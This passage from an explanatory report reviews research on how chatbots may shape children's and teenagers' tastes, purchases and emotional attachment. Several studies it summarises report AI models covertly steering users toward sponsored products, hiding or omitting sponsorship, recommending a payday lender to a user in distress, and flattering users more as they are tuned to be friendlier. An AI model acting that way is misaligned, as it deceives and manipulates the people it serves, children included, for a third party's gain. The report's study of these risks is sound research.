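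The character's familiarity seems to matter. In one experiment that Packer and colleagues review, Kotler and colleagues found that American children aged 2 to 6 preferred foods with a Sesame Street sticker to foods with an unknown character. But the character need not be related to the food. McGale and colleagues put one snack's mascot on another snack's packet, and 149 British children aged 4 to 8 still said the snack tasted better than the same snack in a packet with no character.

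An experiment by Naderer and colleagues most closely resembles what a companion chatbot could do. They showed 363 Austrian children aged 6 to 15 a seven-minute clip from a Smurfs film and then offered them a snack. Children were more likely to pick M&Ms if the clip had shown the sweets in the background, and more likely still if it had shown a character interacting with them. Age made no difference.

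Other studies in the same review did not find that characters made less healthy foods more appealing. A game featuring Dora the Explorer and crisps did not make 132 preschoolers any more likely to choose crisps. In an American experiment with 149 children aged 6 to 9, the less healthy foods did better without a character. Mickey Mouse's endorsement of a chocolate bar did not make 378 Indian teenagers any keener to buy it, though this may be because he doesn't appeal to that age group.

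A chatbot character could be more persuasive than a character on a cereal box or in a film, because it can remember a child's birthday and tell her that it loves a certain game. Kim and colleagues found that 11- to 15-year-olds felt closer to a chatbot that talked like a friend, which is consistent with this idea, but they did not test whether the children would copy its tastes. Most of the evidence so far that characters influence children's tastes comes from studies of cereal boxes and films.

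### Preferring to talk to AI

A child may also come to like the chatbot and prefer talking to it over talking to people. In Common Sense Media's July 2025 survey, about three in ten teenage users said conversations with AI companions were at least as satisfying as those with friends. Of the 19 younger children in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), 8 most enjoyed the session with only the AI, 7 the session with both the AI and a parent, and few the session with only the parent. The AI's novelty may explain this, since children talk to their parents every day.

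Such answers don't show that AI caused the preference. A boy whose classmates are unkind might have preferred a video game or his dog to their company before he had a chatbot. The children who liked Kim and colleagues' friend-like chatbot had poorer family relationships, but those may also have come before the chatbot.

Random assignment deals with this problem. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 American adults, aged 40 on average, talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a person, so they could say yes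 to both.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI (before, after) | Would choose a person (before, after) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

This is good evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot can cause people to want more of them. The group that used ChatGPT daily for non-personal topics hardly changed, so daily use alone was not enough. The personal group happened to be keener on AI from the start, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Only the personal group showed a statistically clear fall in wanting to talk to a person, though most of that group would still choose a person.

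Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards. The researchers did not assign this validation at random, so people who already liked ChatGPT may have confided in it more and received more validation. If validation does make people more likely to choose AI, it could make a girl fonder of the chatbot without making her any fonder of horse stories.

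The study has two other weaknesses. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or did too little to be included, and people who disliked the daily chats were presumably more likely to stop. The survey also recorded what participants said they would choose, not whom they then talked to.

Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments, in which adults spent five minutes telling either an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. Talking to the AI also made people who had originally asked for a human more likely to choose AI. But a stranger on the internet is a weak comparison, because most teenagers can also talk to a friend. The effect on teenagers could be larger because they are still working out whom to confide in, or smaller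 because their friends matter a lot to them.

### Can a chatbot widen a child's interests?

A chatbot will discuss volcanoes, knitting or the Ottoman Empire with a child whose parents know nothing about them, and she can ask as many questions as she likes. For *Ask Me Anything* (2025), researchers built a chatbot for schoolchildren that covered only astronomy, dinosaurs and shoes. The children's conversations were full of wonder and curiosity. They generally trusted its answers, although some first tested it with questions they could already answer. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes longer-term research by Oh and colleagues in which curiosity led children to ask AI about a wide range of subjects.

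Curiosity during a conversation with a chatbot is a promising sign, but it doesn't show that a child has developed a new interest. A boy who asks forty questions about dinosaurs may have loved them since he was three. To show that a chatbot widens children's interests, researchers would have to compare children who used it with children who didn't, and find that more of the users were reading about something new a few months later.

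Chatbots could widen each child's interests while making children more alike. If a chatbot recommends the same five famous science-fiction novels to everyone in a class, the books would be new to a boy who has only read about football, but the whole class may end up reading the same ones.

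## Can a chatbot steer what a child buys?

If a chatbot recommends the same five science-fiction novels to a whole class, it is probably because the books are famous. But a bookseller could also instruct its own chatbot to promote the titles that earn the most. Experiments with adults show that this works well and that most people don't notice. None of those experiments included minors, and several AI companies say that advertisers cannot influence their chatbots' answers. The risk of a chatbot steering a child's spending therefore depends largely on which products the child uses and how they make money.

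### Two thousand adults choose an e-book

The best evidence comes from an online bookshop that Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and participants expected to receive it. The software treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, and someone who chose blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

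One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. One of these three included an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers also told the chatbot to hide the persuasion.

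| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores. Most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot concealed that it was promoting books. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had favoured. The researchers ran the chatbot on five different language models and found no clear differences between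 them.

Labels helped people recognise the promotion but did little to protect them from its influence. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't apply them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have reasonably decided that a sponsored book still sounded good. Persuasion knowledge may not help teenagers much either.

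Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a definition that makes such results easier to compare:

Commercial influence = P(product chosen, with promotion) − P(product chosen, without promotion)

This is the same with-and-without comparison used to measure an induced preference shift, applied to a choice. If the baseline is the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the influence of open persuasion was about 34 points (61.2 − 26.8) and that of hidden persuasion was about 14.

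### Why arguments worked better than position

Putting a sponsored book first in the chat made little difference. The chatbot retrieved only five books at a time, so people could easily look at all of them, and the neutral descriptions gave them no reason to prefer the first. The researchers found practically no difference in wording between the descriptions of sponsored and other books in this version.

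The persuasive chatbot wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others. It often tied the sponsored book to the reader's tastes, and it described the alternatives flatly or added warnings about them. It rarely made outright false claims. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot criticized the alternatives than when it only praised the sponsored book. The models selected these tactics themselves, so this correlation does not prove which tactic worked.

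If a boy asks for a book about dragons, a chatbot could spend a paragraph explaining why one book is perfect for him, then mention that another is rather slow in the middle. Both remarks might be true, but he would have no way of knowing that the first book is also slow in the middle.

### Did people really want the books?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because they would have readily given up books they didn't want. But about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about their choice. It is probably harder to change people's minds about something that matters more to them, such as a bicycle.

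The cash test also suggests that the persuasion shifted demand from one book to another without increasing total demand, so such persuasion might change what a child buys without increasing how much she spends.

The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, and by a negligible 1.2 points on the search page. Only about a third of people had kept their book at first, so a 5-point fall is roughly one in seven of those people, though Salvi and colleagues call the falls modest. Most of these choices pass the endorsement test, but a noticeable minority do not.

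The experiment covered one shopping session and one cheap product. Real advertisers would match products to people rather than choose sponsored products at random, which could make the effect larger. But a ten-year-old usually has to persuade a parent who hasn't heard the chatbot's arguments.

### Adverts inside ordinary answers

An earlier experiment found a large effect with GPT-4, a much older model. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) gave people an imaginary choice between two products and a shopping assistant that subtly favoured one of them. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. Here 61% noticed the steering, far more than in the bookshop, perhaps because favouritism is easier to spot when there are only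 two products. The steering also worked on people who noticed it, though less well.

A chatbot can also mention products when nobody is shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 American adults aged 18 to 70 use a chatbot for about half an hour, for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For some participants, the software inferred their interests from the chat and worked relevant products into its answers about eight times per conversation.

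Most of these participants noticed brand names, but fewer recognised them as advertising. The chatbot's answers to one group carried a small "Sponsored" link, and about half of that group said they hadn't noticed it. A participant whose story featured Marvel said it "didn't seem like it was trying to make me like" the brand. A nine-year-old writing a superhero story would probably be even less likely to suspect advertising.

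The version that combined unlabelled adverts with the better of the two language models got the highest ratings for helpfulness and credibility. Each version had only about 30 users, so that ranking is tentative, but it is a reason not to rely on user ratings to catch hidden adverts. When the researchers later brought up advertising, participants tended to find the practice intrusive and manipulative. Tang and colleagues measured participants' opinions of the answers but not their purchases, and only seven people clicked on any link.

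### Will a chatbot favour a sponsor over its user?

In the bookshop study, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead put a gentler suggestion in the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. They tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a comparable sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

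Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The customers were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people would book the flight.

Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). A child who mentions that she is spending her pocket money might therefore get more honest advice, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. Models also often failed to say that a recommendation was sponsored. GPT-5.1 left this out 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time, even though Claude was relatively unwilling to recommend the expensive flight.

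A version of the test with homework is closer to children's everyday use. When a user asked for help with a problem that the model could solve, Gemini 3 Pro recommended an unnecessary sponsored service 31% of the time. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with maths problems and told the models to promote three study tools, Chegg, Brainly and Photomath. Ten models that anyone can download mentioned at least one of the tools in 68% of their answers on average, with rates ranging from 1% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so only 4% of the time, so the behaviour is avoidable.

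A model that avoids unnecessary adverts can still promote harmful products. GPT-4o, for example, recommended a sponsored payday lender, which offers very expensive short-term loans, to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials. A company that let sponsors advertise through a children's chatbot could not rely on the model to reject unsuitable products.

Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When they repeated the flight test and asked for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. Changing the company's hidden instructions was less effective. Even with hidden instructions to put customers first, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

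However, besides asking for a table, the request told the model to choose on price, which practically settles the choice when one flight costs half as much as the other. A separate request simply to pick the cheapest suitable flight worked almost as well, cutting the rate to 2.4%. There is no equally simple rule for choosing between two novels or two pairs of football boots. The researchers recommend teaching such requests in schools, which seems sensible and inexpensive. A fourteen-year-old could easily learn to ask for a table, but that would not help a five-year-old who talks to a toy and is too young to read one.

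### How a chatbot could reach a child's money

Young children rarely buy anything alone, but they ask for things, and a parent's card may be stored on the device they use. Teenagers may have their own cards. The most visible way for a chatbot's maker to profit from either group is to sell adverts next to the answers.

Qiu and Mei compared companies' official statements as of May 2026. ChatGPT can show labelled adverts below its answers on its free and Go plans, and Microsoft's Copilot also puts adverts below its answers. Google can place them above, below or, in some countries, within the AI-written summaries in its search results. Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly described auctioning sponsored wording inside an answer. As the companies describe them, then, the large assistants are closer to the bookshop's neutral listing than to its persuasion.

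A separate advert can still benefit from the conversation around it. OpenAI and Microsoft match adverts to what the user is discussing. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) reports that people click on adverts in Copilot 73% more often than in traditional search, but that the rate at which clicks lead to sales or similar results is only 16% higher.

Some companies are bringing advertising into chatbot conversations. Kopp reports that in late 2025 Walmart began testing paid recommendations in its shopping assistant's replies. A customer who asks for a good protein powder may get the name of a brand that paid to appear, with a button to add the product to the basket. In April 2026, Snapchat announced chat agents run by brands, which appear in the same part of the app as messages from friends.

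Kopp wrote her report for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group that wants stricter rules, so it is best read as an advocate's analysis. She counts seven of nine companies as "confirmed or likely" to put adverts in AI chats, use the chats to target adverts elsewhere, or both, a total that mixes documented practices with inferences. Kopp makes a good case that companies are building these advertising channels, but she doesn't measure how much they change what children buy. She plausibly predicts that a companion that knows a teenager's insecurities could sell to that teenager better than any traditional advert.

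Chats can also affect the adverts people see elsewhere. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI to personalise adverts on its other services, and Kopp says Meta gave users no way to opt out. Someone who tells Meta AI that he has taken up running may see adverts for shoes on Instagram. Children's chats could be a valuable source of information about them, if a company allowed their use, because some children already tell chatbots what they want to buy or own.

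Companion apps have less need for outside advertisers, because they can sell users more access to the companion. Replika relies on subscriptions, and by the end of 2025 Character.AI had premium subscriptions, adverts and a virtual currency. The timing of a charge may matter as much as its size. A girl who is asked to pay on the first day can try another app, but after two months she has to weigh the price against losing a character that knows about Maya and her football team. None of the experiments above tested this, but companies have an obvious reason to let children become attached before charging them.

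Virtual currency also makes prices harder to follow. If 500 tokens cost $4.99 and an outfit for a character costs 180 tokens, a ten-year-old would need long division to work out that the outfit costs about $1.80. She may also have 320 tokens left over that she can use only in that app.

Parents may keep spending after they buy an AI toy. A toy that can tell a 5-year-old to find a charger could also tell her about the other animals in the range, and its maker could charge a monthly fee to keep it talking. Werner and colleagues suggest that advertising to children through talking toys might deserve a complete ban. That seems right for the youngest children, who may struggle to recognise a sales pitch from a toy they treat as a friend.

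Finally, a chatbot can take the order itself. Qiu and Mei list checkouts built for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search service. These save adults time, but they also leave less time for a child to lose interest or a parent to say no. Kopp reports that voice purchasing on Amazon's Alexa is on by default and charges the account holder. A child too young to type can place an order unless a parent has set a code or restricted purchases to recognised voices.

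### What companies promise for under-18s

OpenAI says it does not show adverts to users under 18. This is a substantial protection, but it works only if the company knows a user's age or predicts it correctly. Anthropic says Claude will stay free of adverts, and it doesn't allow minors to use it.

Microsoft's rule is weaker. According to Kopp, children's Copilot accounts get no personalised adverts but can still get others. Amazon's children's mode switches off voice purchasing, but parents have to turn the mode on. A child who speaks to an ordinary Alexa device is using an adult's account.

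Even a complete ban on selling adverts shown to minors would leave some marketing untouched. A character could still recommend its own premium version. Brands can also rewrite their web pages so that chatbots are more likely to find and recommend them, and Kopp describes a growing industry that helps them do it. The brand pays the chatbot's maker nothing, so the maker can keep its promise about adverts even when a child receives a recommendation that a brand has paid to influence.

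European Union law bans platforms from using profiles of minors to choose which adverts to show them, but the ban covers only adverts that the platform is paid to promote. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran six automated TikTok accounts in Germany for ten days in December 2025. Three posed as 16- or 17-year-olds and three as 20- or 21-year-olds. The researchers paired each minor's account with an adult's, and both accounts in a pair liked and saved videos about the same subject, which was beauty, fitness or gaming.

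| | Minors' accounts | Adults' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Adverts bought from TikTok | 28 (1%) | 515 (11%) |
| Other promotional videos | 237 (10%) | 566 (12%) |

TikTok seems to have kept nearly all of its own adverts away from the minors' accounts. But videos in which influencers or brands promoted products were almost as common for minors as for adults. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 such videos that the minors' accounts received, and about 92% of the 237 matched the account's interest.

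Solarova and colleagues describe this match as strong profiling of minors, but an account that likes beauty videos will get more beauty videos of every kind, including promotional ones. The audit doesn't show that TikTok singled out the promotional videos. It also used only three minors' accounts, and the beauty account received 148 of the 237 videos. Still, a 16-year-old who asked for make-up tips would have seen a lot of marketing that the law does not treat as advertising, and the same could happen with a chatbot.

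### A rough estimate for 1,000 teenagers

None of these studies measured what minors spend through chatbots. Kopp cites an estimate that AI companions earned $82 million in the first half of 2025, but this covers users of all ages. We can still roughly gauge the scale of sponsored recommendations' influence by multiplying the number of teenagers exposed to them by the likely effect.

| Step | Value | Basis |
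|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who use chatbots | 640 of 1,000 | Pew survey, US ages 13–17 |
| Users who shop with a chatbot's help | 27%, or about 173 | Australian survey, ages 10–17; includes trip planning |
| Choices each discusses with it in a year | 12 | Assumption |
| Conversations in which it pushes a sponsor | 10% | Assumption |
| Choices that switch to the sponsored product | 34% | Salvi and colleagues, adults choosing e-books |
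| Choices that end in a purchase | 50% | Assumption |
| Extra cost of the sponsored product | $5 | Assumption |

The calculation is:

640 × 0.27 × 12 × 0.10 × 0.34 × 0.50 ≈ 35 purchases a year

At $5 extra per purchase, the 1,000 teenagers and their families would spend about $175 more a year. That is less than 20 cents per teenager, or about a dollar for each one who shops with a chatbot. The estimate counts only the higher price, because persuasion did not make the adults in the bookshop any keener to keep their books. If chatbots also led teenagers to buy things they would not otherwise have bought, the total would be higher.

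The estimate depends most on how often chatbots promote sponsors. The total ranges from zero, if companies keep paid promotion out of minors' conversations, to about $1,750, if every shopping conversation includes it. Differences between teenagers and adults matter less. Among the adults, 27% chose a sponsored book without any persuasion, so even if persuasion worked on every teenager, the effect could rise only from 34 percentage points to 73, or about double.

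Subscriptions could easily cost more. Roughly 100 of the 1,000 teenagers will have used a dedicated companion app. If 5 of them pay $10 a month only because they became attached to a character, the extra spending is $600 a year. Both the 5 and the $10 are assumptions, and none of the experiments described here helps improve them. All of the extra spending would fall on five families, at $120 a year each.

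## Can a chatbot make people emotionally dependent?

A teenager who pays $10 a month to keep talking to a chatbot character may simply enjoy its company. She is emotionally dependent only if she still needs it when it no longer pleases or helps her, and the rest of her life suffers as a result. Randomised trials are the best way to test whether chatbots cause such dependence, because lonely people may be more drawn to chatbots in the first place.

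The main trials so far recruited adults. Within a month, friendly chatbots made users somewhat more attached to them but did not clearly improve users' health or social lives. The trials produced conflicting results on loneliness. They were too short to show whether mild attachment grows into dependence, and most were too small to detect a serious problem affecting, say, one person in 200.

### Liking and wanting

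Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but they can also want something they no longer enjoy. A boy may open a game every morning to keep up his streak long after the game has started to bore him. In severe addictions to drugs or gambling, people pursue something they enjoy less and less, even though it obviously harms them. Researchers therefore treat wanting something more while liking it less as a possible early sign of dependence.

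This is only a possible sign of dependence, because something similar happens in good relationships. The excitement of a new friendship fades while the attachment deepens. Telling dependence from healthy attachment requires checking whether the person gets anything else from the relationship, such as feeling better understood or happier.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of this with chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking, chatbot behaviour that presents the system as a friend, for example through jokes, claimed feelings and gradual self-disclosure.

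### Turning friendliness up and down

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each piece of a reply. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer:

new numbers = model's numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added to the model's numbers. If one of those numbers is 0.40 and the matching number in the vector is 0.10, a λ of 0.5 raises the model's number to 0.45 and a λ of −1 lowers it to 0.30. Changing a single number has little effect, but shifting the whole list in the right direction changes how the model replies.

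To find that direction, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that stayed formal. Software adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal ones more likely. The researchers then applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download.

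The researchers steered the chatbot to be friendly rather than using written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can undo instructions by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. In their tests, such requests moved instructed chatbots by about four points on a ten-point scale of friendliness, and strongly steered ones by less than a quarter of a point. Steering also let the researchers increase friendliness in even steps.

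Using the vector to make the model friendlier also raised its sycophancy score, from 37% to 89% over the widest range the researchers tested. The trials used a narrower range, but the friendlier versions probably still flattered people more, and this may explain some of the effects.

### What happened over four weeks

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave each person one of five doses, from −1 (most formal) to +1 (most friendly). They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 other adults had one conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

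These are the differences between people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions and those who talked to the relationship-avoiding versions, measured on scales from 0 to 100 and averaged over the month.

| What people rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
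| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems or advice | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (end of month) | +5.8 |

In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. About half of this change came from people finding the friendly versions less engaging, and half from finding the formal ones more engaging. Ratings of helpfulness stayed steady.

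Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose by nearly 2 points a week. It rose with every version of the chatbot, though slightly faster with the friendlier ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations and so had more to be sad about. They were also losing a small paid job, which may have affected some of their answers. The feeling of being understood, which one would hope to see grow in a deepening friendship, declined over the month, and faster with the friendlier versions.

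The researchers also used a test that didn't rely only on ratings, in which participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. On average, people were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to friendly versions than to formal ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the most formal version. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse afterwards, perhaps because a businesslike answer to a fond farewell is disheartening.

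Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call signals of dependency formation.

That 23% is easy to misread because ratings vary from week to week, so some people would land in this group by chance. Some people who talked to the formal versions landed in it too. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a formal one, about one more ended up in the group. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11.

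Even these extra people were not necessarily dependent. The trial measured their wanting by how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended, which is much less serious than giving up swimming. It provides good evidence that a chatbot can cause the first part of emotional dependence, a wish for its company that persists after some of the pleasure has faded, but it doesn't show that this wish crowded out anything else.

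### No gain in health

People who talked to the friendly versions felt slightly better right after a conversation than those who talked to the formal versions, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups' emotional health (mood, anxiety and general wellbeing) was practically identical, and their social health (loneliness and contact with friends and family) did not clearly differ.

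The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics, about three times the effect of friendliness. Their emotional health was also slightly worse than the politics group's at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the politics group was a little better off. The gap may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing politics daily rather than harm from discussing emotional topics.

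People noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this hardly changed how attached they became. Those who talked to a friendly version without memory still tended to think it remembered more than the formal version did. Children might therefore be just as fond of a talking toy bear without memory, but nobody tested this.

### Chatbots are getting friendlier

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of friendliness (a dose of +0.5). People were less drawn to the friendliest version, perhaps because a chatbot that gushes about its feelings puts them off. A company that used A/B tests to find the most engaging level of friendliness would therefore probably choose a moderate one, which in this trial also produced the most attachment.

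Ordinary chatbots have been moving towards that level. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost a point a year. The median 2025 model behaved much like the researchers' model at a dose of 0.28.

The scoring depended on one AI model's judgement of single replies and doesn't cover anything released in 2026. A model that seems warm in a test can also spend most of its time on ordinary tasks, such as explaining fractions. Still, a rise of nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale is large, and it applies to assistants as well as companions, so teenagers may encounter a moderately friendly chatbot without looking for an artificial friend.

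### Why heavy users look worse off

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another large trial, with 981 adults over 28 days. This is the same trial in which Shi and colleagues later found a growing preference for AI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial and a study of ordinary ChatGPT use.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a topic of conversation and either text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, which made nine groups. At the end, they found no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, which means use that a person struggles to control or that causes trouble.

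The researchers did find that, in every group, people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, spent less time with others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not how long people used ChatGPT.

Heavy chatbot users could be lonelier on average even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, because lonely teenagers might use it more. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but something else can still affect both loneliness and use later. For example, if a girl's best friend stops speaking to her in the second week of a study, she may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without either change causing the other. Dependence and heavy use are linked almost by definition, because someone who feels unable to do without a chatbot will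 use it a lot.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to see whether changes in loneliness or in chatbot use come first. People who felt less connected on a broad measure of social connection went on to use social chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict later connection. More chatbot use did predict more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. The influence may well run in both directions, but the study wasn't randomised, so it can't rule out other causes.

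Phang and colleagues found that most ordinary use of ChatGPT was fairly unemotional. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language or dependence, and surveyed 4,076 users. "Power users", who had been among the thousand heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, were only slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not.

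A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, which limits what we can learn from the trials. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people on each dose. If a dose made one person in 200 seriously dependent, that would be about two people, and the averages would hardly change. A trial can show that the typical adult is unharmed and still miss a harm that would affect thousands of people on a service with a million users.

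### Do companions make people less lonely?

The most encouraging results come from shorter experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared people who chatted with an AI companion with others who talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Chatting with the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. It also helped more than people had expected.

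The companion's manner seems to have mattered. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a deliberately useless bot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. The researchers attribute this mainly to people feeling heard. In a further experiment, talking to a companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week also reduced people's loneliness.

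These benefits are probably real, but the researchers measured loneliness around the time of each conversation. People often feel less alone just after spending fifteen minutes with an attentive listener, but they may feel as lonely as before by the next morning. To have a lasting effect on loneliness, a chatbot would have to change something about the rest of a person's day.

A longer study did find lasting differences. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a group who regularly shared their feelings with Replika and completed its psychological assessments. They were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. They were following a structured programme, so the study is weaker evidence about people who use Replika however they like.

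Two other trials tested chatbots more strictly by comparing them with other daily activities. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with 296 first-semester university students, the closest of these groups to teenagers. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the diary.

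The students did not use the chatbot much. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports an average of eight to ten messages a day. Students who texted a person exchanged about as many, so low use can't explain the difference. A fellow student can become someone to sit next to in a lecture, which may be why even a short exchange of texts helped.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, though a daily habit is not necessarily emotional dependence.

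### Newer trials with less encouraging results

The largest trial of personal conversations with AI, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found that they made people lonelier than a control group. The researchers asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those asked to talk to AI found the conversations pleasant, but they became less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

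This is important evidence, partly because people chose their own chatbot and used it at home. But in such a large trial, a statistically clear effect may still be small. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) estimated that even 8,000 completed responses would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be about 0.6 points.

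The control group also did nothing in place of the conversations. People who had to examine their feelings every day for a month might have become gloomier whether they did it with a chatbot, a diary or a relative. The researchers anticipated this possibility in their plan and call it rumination. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might reinforce grievances in some cases and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics were slightly worse for people than politics, which fits this explanation.

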